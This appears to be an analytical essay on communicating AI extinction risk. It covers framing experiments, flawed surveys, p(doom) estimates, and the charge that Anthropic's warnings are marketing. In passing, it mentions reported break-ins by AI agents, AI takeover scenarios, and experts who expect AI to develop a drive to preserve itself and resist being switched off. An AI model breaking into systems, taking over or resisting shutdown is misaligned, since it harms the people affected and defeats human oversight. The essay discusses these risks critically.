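One explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing views, so they minimise or reject the message that reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues think the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is likely to have this effect. Their own results are evidence against the explanation, though. The children theme ranked second, and focus group participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Weapons of mass destruction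 also ranked above inequality, which kills nobody directly. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss another difficulty, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion on nuclear weapons by depicting mass death. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, a message's effect depends on whether people can relate to the danger, and the avoidance of death explains little.

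Another proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every three months will be 16 times as large after a year, but a person who sees it grow from one to two and expects the same increase each quarter will predict five. Someone who makes this mistake about AI will find a forecast such as *AI 2027* far-fetched. This could well explain why people resist an argument built on rapid self-improvement, but not why they prefer a message about jobs, since they would also underestimate how fast AI could take over work.

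The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Most people have had a job and many have children, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Of the three explanations, this one fits the ranking best, though not perfectly, because people without children also put the children theme second. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call World Guardians, who feel their own jobs are fairly safe but worry about future generations. Perhaps a danger has to be easy to imagine, whether or not it threatens the person imagining it.

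A simpler possibility is that people may be less willing to sign a petition about existential harm because they consider it unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought it less likely than immediate harm. If disbelief is the reason, the remedy would be a better argument or new evidence, whereas a campaign that avoided the subject would leave the disbelief unchanged. Events since the survey give this explanation some support. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post about extinction, which followed a summer of reported break-ins by AI agents. Attention does not necessarily lead to action, but in 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues had cited three years of low public interest as evidence that the theme could not attract attention.

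They advise campaigning on jobs and children, then steering the resulting pressure towards measures that would also help against catastrophes, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but acknowledge that it may not happen and that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. The plan depends on laws that serve both purposes. An audit requirement might do so, but a limit on how powerful a system anyone may build has little to do with children's use of chatbots, and a campaign for it would eventually have to bring up extinction. Campaigners who had kept quiet about their main fear until then could expect opponents to ask why.

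### Fear, hope and single victims

Warnings can differ in tone as well as subject. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups, each of which read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI. All three said that powerful future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

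The frightening article did the most to raise people's estimate of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in development. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to oversee AI, with no significant difference between them, though average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. These readers were also more inclined to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the frightening one. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more willing to read about the subject or discuss it.

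These results conflict with the idea that people shut out any message about death. They also suggest that a campaigner who wants a law passed should use part of the message to explain why the law would help. The student warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the hopeful article, such as a better example, could have produced its results.

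Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm such as a deepfake, a biased face-recognition system or a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one following a single victim and the other giving statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but more so after the single-victim versions. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis vividness accounted for nearly all of the difference in concern.

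The difference was only 0.06 points on the measure of concern, and with so many participants even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The role of vividness is also uncertain, since readers may call a story vivid because it alarmed them. For someone who warns of extinction, the most useful detail is that the most compelling story was invented. It was about a future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Ward and colleagues point out that existential risks are hard to present in this way because they concern billions of people and have not happened, but the events in this story had not happened either.

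### Why a control group matters

The first attempts to measure the effect of such messages were simpler. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about these dangers, showed news articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch people (*Paper Summary*, 2023). Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% after. Videos had a larger effect than articles. She also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and afterwards 40% listed AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before.

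The weakness is that every participant saw a warning. A person who answers a question, watches Elon Musk talk about the dangers of AI and then gets the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Some will give a higher number the second time to be helpful. Others will do so because AI is now on their minds, and an advertisement for a chatbot might have had the same effect.

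Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* used an even weaker design because it didn't ask people about their concern before the reading. Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts on catastrophic risk, then asked whether reading it had affected their concern. The possible answers were "less concerned", "no change", and three degrees of "more concerned". After about three minutes, 79% chose one of the last three, and Wilson concluded that it is highly feasible to influence how people feel about AI risk.

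The 79% figure can't support the conclusion. The wording of the question implies that the reading may have changed people's minds, and three of the five possible answers are that it did. Suppose another 100 people had read a neutral article on how chatbots work, and 30% of them had then said they were more concerned. Wilson's texts would account for 49 of the 79 percentage points, and the rest would come from the question, the answers on offer and the wish to please. If 70% had said so after the neutral article, Wilson's texts would account for only 9 points. There was no such comparison group, so nobody knows which is nearer the truth.

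In the Oxford dissertation, by contrast, the readers and the control group answered the same question about the risk itself, without having to report whether their views had changed. The share giving the highest rating was seven percentage points higher among the readers. This result is much more informative than the 79% figure, though the effect is much smaller.

### Experts, company heads and people who resign

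Most campaigners assume that the speaker matters as well as the message. None of these experiments tested this by giving random groups the same paragraph attributed to different speakers, such as a professor, a chief executive or a former employee. Their hints about the value of citing experts are not very encouraging for people who rely on long lists of signatures.

One of Wilson's four texts reported that experts are concerned. It scored an average of 1.52 on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). A story in which people gradually lose control of AI scored 1.88, an analogy for superintelligence 1.36, and an explanation of how machines pursue goals too literally 1.24. With about 25 readers per text, these differences could easily be due to chance. The expert text was by far the quickest to read, taking a minute and a half compared with more than four minutes for the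 story, so it may do well for the time it takes. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages on jobs and children worked better when they described the risk than when they appealed to a consensus or to what other people think.

A consensus on AI risk is also difficult to claim. Some of the most eminent people in the field signed the Statement on AI Risk, but other eminent people, such as Melanie Mitchell, reject the argument behind it. An audience that hears from both sides learns that the experts disagree. Georgiadis's respondents considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels, yet much of the field's outreach money goes to YouTube.

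Company heads know things outsiders don't, since they see systems before release, and they have been unusually frank about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of misuse and autonomous AI that could threaten millions of lives (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But many people are already suspicious of company heads. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

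An employee who resigns has seen the same systems and gives up a salary to talk about them. Coxon was not the only one to do so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) includes a post by Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and wanted to inform the public from outside. According to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*), Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, so he does not stand to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. Former employees may have other interests, such as a new career as a critic, and they can describe the company only up to the day they left.

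The response to Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 is weak evidence that resigning gets a speaker heard. Jan Leike's similar post about leaving OpenAI drew far fewer views in 2024. Coxon posted after the summer's break-ins, Hubinger backed him up from inside Anthropic, and within days the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks credit those calls with part of the surge in attention. Because so many people were speaking at once, nobody can tell how much of the surge was due to Coxon.

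### The charge that the warnings are marketing

People who distrust warnings from AI companies suspect several different motives. The simplest is advertising, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. The Los Angeles Times raised this suspicion in 2023, and the suspicion grew when the companies prepared to sell shares. When Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed to be struggling to balance their public messages on safety against the need to win over developers and score marketing points.

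A second suspicion is that companies frighten the public to get rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on appropriate fear of the technology. MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, an Indonesian account of the quarrel, reports the reply of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that the company sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and it would make no sense to damage them. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic one of the good guys, and disclosed that his firm owned part of it. Amodei's answer is reasonable but incomplete, because most of the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are not the ones that would compete with it by building their own.

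Coxon expected the charge that such warnings are advertising. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, he wrote that people developing AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was no publicity stunt. Hubinger insisted that he and others at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" it. Employees can be sincere while their company's marketing department is calculating, but these two researchers also said publicly that their employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which is an unlikely way to promote it.

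Others look at what the company has given up. In November 2026 Amodei argued over this with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, and Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists both men's examples. Amodei's were supporting a Californian safety law, placing strict filters on biological questions, delaying a model's release, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Department of War over how it may use Anthropic's models. Calvin's included $500 billion in deals for computing power, an abandoned promise to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Zvi accepted that Amodei's examples had been expensive for the company, but added that in several cases other considerations had forced it to act. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. The charge is therefore hard to refute, because a critic can treat any sacrifice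 as a longer-term investment in reputation.

A dispute from July 2026 tests the charge of self-interest slightly better. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign. Its refusal fits the charge, because restrictions would protect its sales. But commercial interest alone would also have kept Google and OpenAI from signing, since they too depend on selling access to closed models, and both signed.

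Those who play down the risk have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. The French company Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that it is itself a risk to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe. Both companies may be sincere, but both would profit if people agreed with them. A speaker's motives are a good reason to check a claim, but they are weak evidence of whether it is true. Readers can check the case for the risk because people with no AI company to promote, such as Soares, make it at greater length.

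### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* and gathered signatures for it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the same organisation's one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

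People who think the warnings are a sales trick believe the danger is exaggerated, while many of the signers think it is real and that Anthropic is adding to it. Both can sign because the petition reports what Anthropic says about self-improving AI without stating whether it is true. Steven Pinker, who rejects the argument for loss of control, could therefore sign alongside Soares. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) also identifies Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, as a signer. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signers on the first day, and there were more than 1,000 within a week.

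The accusations rest partly on documents. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In February, the company had removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told The National that Anthropic's leaders publicly warn of extinction but privately boast to investors about the technology that could cause it. The contrast is fair, but the boast was also public, since anyone can read the filing.

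Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. When Coxon made similar accusations in September, a spokesperson replied that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat from safety pledges across the industry, including by firms that once ruled out most military work. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

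The statement did not visibly put off investors, who bought more than $81 billion of shares in the largest stock-market launch on record. Its effect on the public is harder to guess. Readers might conclude that Anthropic's warnings are insincere and there is nothing to fear, or that the danger is too serious to entrust to any company. An organisation that wants people to worry about extinction risks undermining its own message when it attacks the credibility of the best-known company that agrees with it.

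The organisers answer in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* that Anthropic enjoys a "halo effect" even among people who study AI safety, and that its leaders provide nearly all of the field's funding. They say researchers who might criticise the company fear for their grants and careers. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, so the sale will increase the amount of money that critics could lose. If the organisers are right, an audience that wants an independent opinion of Anthropic cannot assume that a safety organisation will provide one either.

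## Stating a probability

Hubinger backed up Coxon's warning in September 2026 with a probability. Millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely quote such odds to one another, at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the result as an online panic. Hubinger had at least specified that the estimate was for the death of all humans within the next decade. When a speaker gives only a percentage, listeners can't tell what the speaker expects.

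### What a bare percentage leaves open

A researcher might put the chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years at 60%. If it arrives, she sees a 40% chance that people lose control of it, and if they do, a 50% chance that everyone dies. Assuming for simplicity that anything that goes wrong does so within the same ten years, she multiplies these figures to get her overall chances. Her p(doom) therefore depends on the question, since she gets 24% for people losing control and 12% for everyone dying.

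| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction within ten years? | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 12% |
| If superintelligence arrives, will it cause extinction? | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Will people lose control of AI within ten years? | 0.6 × 0.4 | 24% |
| If superintelligence arrives, will people lose control of it? | 0.4 | 40% |

She could say 12% on one programme and 40% on the next without changing her mind. The 20% and the 40% are conditional probabilities, which assume something else happens first, and a listener who misses the "if" will think she is far more pessimistic than she is.

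Two people can also give the same figure and disagree about nearly every assumption behind it. Suppose her colleague thinks superintelligence has only a 15% chance of arriving within ten years, but that if it does, there is an 80% chance that people would lose control of it and then certainly all die. He gets 12% too, but unlike her, he probably thinks there is time to prepare.

Speakers seldom mention what they assume people will do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) used asteroids to explain the difficulty. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it and might well succeed, so a forecaster who counts on that will give a very low chance of extinction. If a government then cancelled the deflection because the chance was so low, the forecast would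 be wrong. A forecaster can leave human action out of an estimate for asteroids but not for AI, because without human action there would be no AI, and companies work on keeping their systems controllable anyway, since customers want that. She therefore has to describe the efforts she is assuming.

It also matters whether a researcher worked out her number independently or moved it towards other people's. If ten researchers each adjust their figures to the other nine, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be. One critic of p(doom) wrote that he fails whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence turns out well. In that sense his figure is 100%, and he wants people to use that figure if they are calculating an average.

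Finally, a percentage doesn't show how much the speaker knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. A sensible estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have one. But the three hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the real chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower limit belief and the upper limit plausibility, and attributes the gap to ignorance.

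An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could likewise be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of survival. Or she could be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of survival and otherwise ignorant, which also gives 25% because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. Lohn wants officials to ask as well how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions, but answering them in words seems more helpful than answering them in numbers, because an expert who can only guess at one number would then be guessing at three.

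Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that the average risk is misleading when a forecaster multiplies several steps whose probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Each step averages 50%, so the average for the disaster is 12.5%. But all three chances are high in only one case out of eight, and in the other seven the risk is below 1%. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection should still use the 12.5%, but finding out which case she is in would be very valuable.

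### Paul Christiano's several answers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a list of his own probabilities in 2023, largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reprints the list with diagrams. Christiano defines "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
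|---|---|
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because AI takes over | 11% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| AI takes over, including smarter AI that the first systems build | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The last figure is so high because it includes futures that people ruin without an AI takeover, and ruined futures in which everybody survives. A reporter could accurately attribute either 11% or 46% to Christiano. Shortly before, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 10–20%. Its figures ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky, and it didn't define what they measured. One commenter on Christiano's post, who put the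 chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and so had overestimated how much they disagreed.

Forecasts that cover different periods are also hard to compare. Another commenter wanted to compare Christiano with Vitalik Buterin, who had given a p(doom) of about 12% and a chance of at least 9% that humans are extinct by 2050. But Christiano's period begins when somebody builds powerful AI. If that happened in 2045 and everyone died nine years later, his forecast would cover the deaths and Buterin's forecast for 2050 would not.

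Christiano's table gives a 15% chance that AI built by humans takes over, assuming that people try to prevent it. In the discussion he put the chance at about 50% if nobody makes any effort to prevent it, and conceded that "no effort" is hard to define. A more pessimistic participant put it at 95% or more if the measures people try turn out to be insufficient. Assuming that the measures are insufficient comes close to assuming a takeover, so the gap between 50% and 95% exaggerates their disagreement.

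He said he might give 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new, and asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. A journalist shouldn't report a move from 20% to 25% in such an imprecise estimate as news. Only the 15% estimate was closely related to his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figures for experts as a group come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its October 2023 survey. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, offered most of them $50, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe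 disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

At least half of the people asked the broadest question answered 5% or less, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Either the median of 5% or the mean is a fair summary, as long as the writer says which it is.

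Respondents gave higher figures in the bottom row, for extinction through loss of control, than for extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. The groups were random and large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question includes a cause.

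Wording made an even bigger difference to dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain a gap of almost 70 years between such similar events. They took it as a sign that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to the future.

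Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined, partly because some of them required respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because nobody had specified how the extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the six venues included no conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to answer.

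Grace replied to such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have signed up to register their fear of extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit in protest partway through. Most tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result, although it can't show what the 85% who never answered think.

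Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the survey's 5% is for extinction and how much is for "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents' written comments were about outcomes other than extinction. "Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" therefore simplifies the result and may mislead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that an earlier survey of researchers, from 2019, had a median of 2% for an outcome as bad as extinction.

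### How 162 answers became half of all AI researchers

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction comes from the 2022 edition of the survey. AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 researchers and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered the question about human inability to control AI, and 81 of them gave a probability of 10% or more. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) traces how the claim spread. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology made it a main argument in a popular talk, presenting it as the belief of half of AI researchers. Max Tegmark repeated it in *Time* without mentioning inability to control AI. Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that more than 700 top academics had answered the question. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* reported on Harris's talk under a headline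 that left out the 10% and claimed that half of AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction.

People who quoted the figure thus attributed it to researchers in general rather than to the survey's respondents, and they left out severe disempowerment. They also chose the wording with a median of 10% over a very similar one with a median of 5%. Even the 2023 paper at one point mistakenly describes people who gave "10% or higher" as giving more than 10%. This error can change the share considerably because so many people choose 10% as a round number.

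Sundin erred in the opposite direction by dividing 162 by 4,271 and reporting a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts showed each version of the question to a random part of the sample, as the *FAQ* explains about the similar 2023 survey. The 162 people therefore represent the 738 respondents fairly well, and the response rate to quote is 17% (738 of 4,271). His better point is that the survey could also be used to support the opposite headline. On a broader question, 20% of respondents put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or higher, while 9% gave an extremely bad outcome that chance.

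Campaigners often illustrated the claim by asking who would board an aeroplane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin objected that there was no aeroplane yet, or even a blueprint, and that one might as well have asked the Wright brothers whether jumbo jets were safe. The comparison does suggest that the respondents had examined an existing system, when they were guessing about one nobody had built.

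### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful estimates. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated threats to humanity, and the institute paid them for persuading others. By the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds in months of argument, so ignorance of the other group's reasons does not fully explain the disagreement.

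The Forecasting Research Institute has attached more conditions to its questions in its later work. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers that a panel of experts gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
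|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Readers can weight the columns by how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats everything else as slow gets 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100. A headline that gave only the 10% would leave out the condition of rapid progress, which accounts for most of that figure.

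Even professional forecasters can misstate what they measured. For *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. The average answer was 23%. The accompanying report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

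Figures for different groups rarely answer the same question, as this list of medians shows.

| Group | Outcome and period | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
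| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | about 50% |

The Harvard audience's median answer was ten times the researchers' median on almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives several possible reasons. The audience had chosen to come, the organisers had added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of typing a number, and AI had improved a good deal in the two years between the surveys. The highest medians in the list come from people who chose to attend an event on the subject or make a career of it. They may have already been worried when they made that choice, or have become worried by studying the subject.

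In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he invited, to find the beliefs behind such gaps. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own, and thought people could always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument for loss of control, or had only heard of it.

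Field concludes that communicators should begin by explaining the concepts. This may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that reading would worry the others. Also, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. When two experts give very different numbers, the clusters show that it is useful to ask whether people can switch such a system off and whether it would resist.

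### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan had given up the argument that talk of extinction distracts people, but still objects to putting a probability on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has to justify a probability, and that none of the usual methods works for extinction by AI. Insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids they have never observed because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts with large ones. Nobody has such a model for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that deaths caused by AI so far would not help either, since they involve today's systems and not the future ones people fear.

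This leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record can't justify that trust. One forecaster knows the exact probability of every event. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. The two differ only on rare events, where the standard scoring rules hardly penalise his error. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections could therefore overestimate the probability of extinction ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

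Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and they are not against academic forecasting. But they object when governments use such probabilities to restrict what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, because a government owes those people reasons they can examine. They favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

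Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since people can check who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement scenarios and other tools. This holds for near-term progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, but it doesn't show how to check a figure for extinction. AI Impacts argues more convincingly that every policy on AI is already a bet on how dangerous it is, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. The surveys' rough figures were also enough to disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

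One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noticed that they are themselves confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer most such complaints by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and people who accept it can still think the danger is large. Their essay gives good reasons not to use 10% in a cost-benefit calculation, but no reason to believe that the true figure is tiny.

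Some people who are very worried about AI also want to retire the term p(doom). One argued on a forum that it is ambiguous and strange to ordinary listeners, who hear an unfamiliar idea in unfamiliar language and reject both. Opponents dismiss the number as made up, and the conversation turns to the philosophy of probability. Quoting a high figure has also become a way to signal group membership. The forum writer would instead tell a general audience that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. Another critic added that a bare number sounds like a fact of nature and hides the power people have over the outcome, so he would say "if we keep going down this path" before giving any percentage.

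Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, asks all his guests for their p(doom) and defended the practice. More than a third of them give a figure outside the range of 10% to 90%. He agreed that if everyone were within that range, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. In one debate, Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. Without the numbers, both could have said that they take the risk seriously. Another defender of the practice had met AI researchers who seemed cheerful, but when he asked them for a figure, he learned that they expected to die. He added that a climate scientist and an AI researcher may mean entirely different things when they call a risk "high".

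A speaker who puts the risk at 10% also makes it clear that she isn't asking anyone to worry about a one-in-a-billion chance. Some older arguments for working on existential risk multiplied a minuscule probability by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and many listeners felt manipulated.

The critics' best argument against stating a probability is that vague words are obviously vague. A listener who hears "I'm worried about AI" knows he has to ask what the speaker means, but if he hears "40%", he thinks he already knows. This is a strong objection to a bare number, but it is much weaker once the speaker says what the number refers to. She can also leave the number out when she has no time to explain it.

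### How people read and produce probabilities

A probability that alarms a speaker may not alarm others. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would have put the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

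Experimental evidence suggests that many people have no stable estimate in mind. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in different formats. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

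The format and the examples changed together, so either could be responsible. The examples were all of unlikely events, which may have led respondents to think that a small number was the right answer. AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey. A researcher who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small risks, gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. The finding is more worrying for polls of the general public, where an average p(doom) may reflect the layout of the answer box.

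The public does not always give higher numbers than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. A speaker who assumes that her listeners are already more frightened than she is could be wrong about these smaller disasters.

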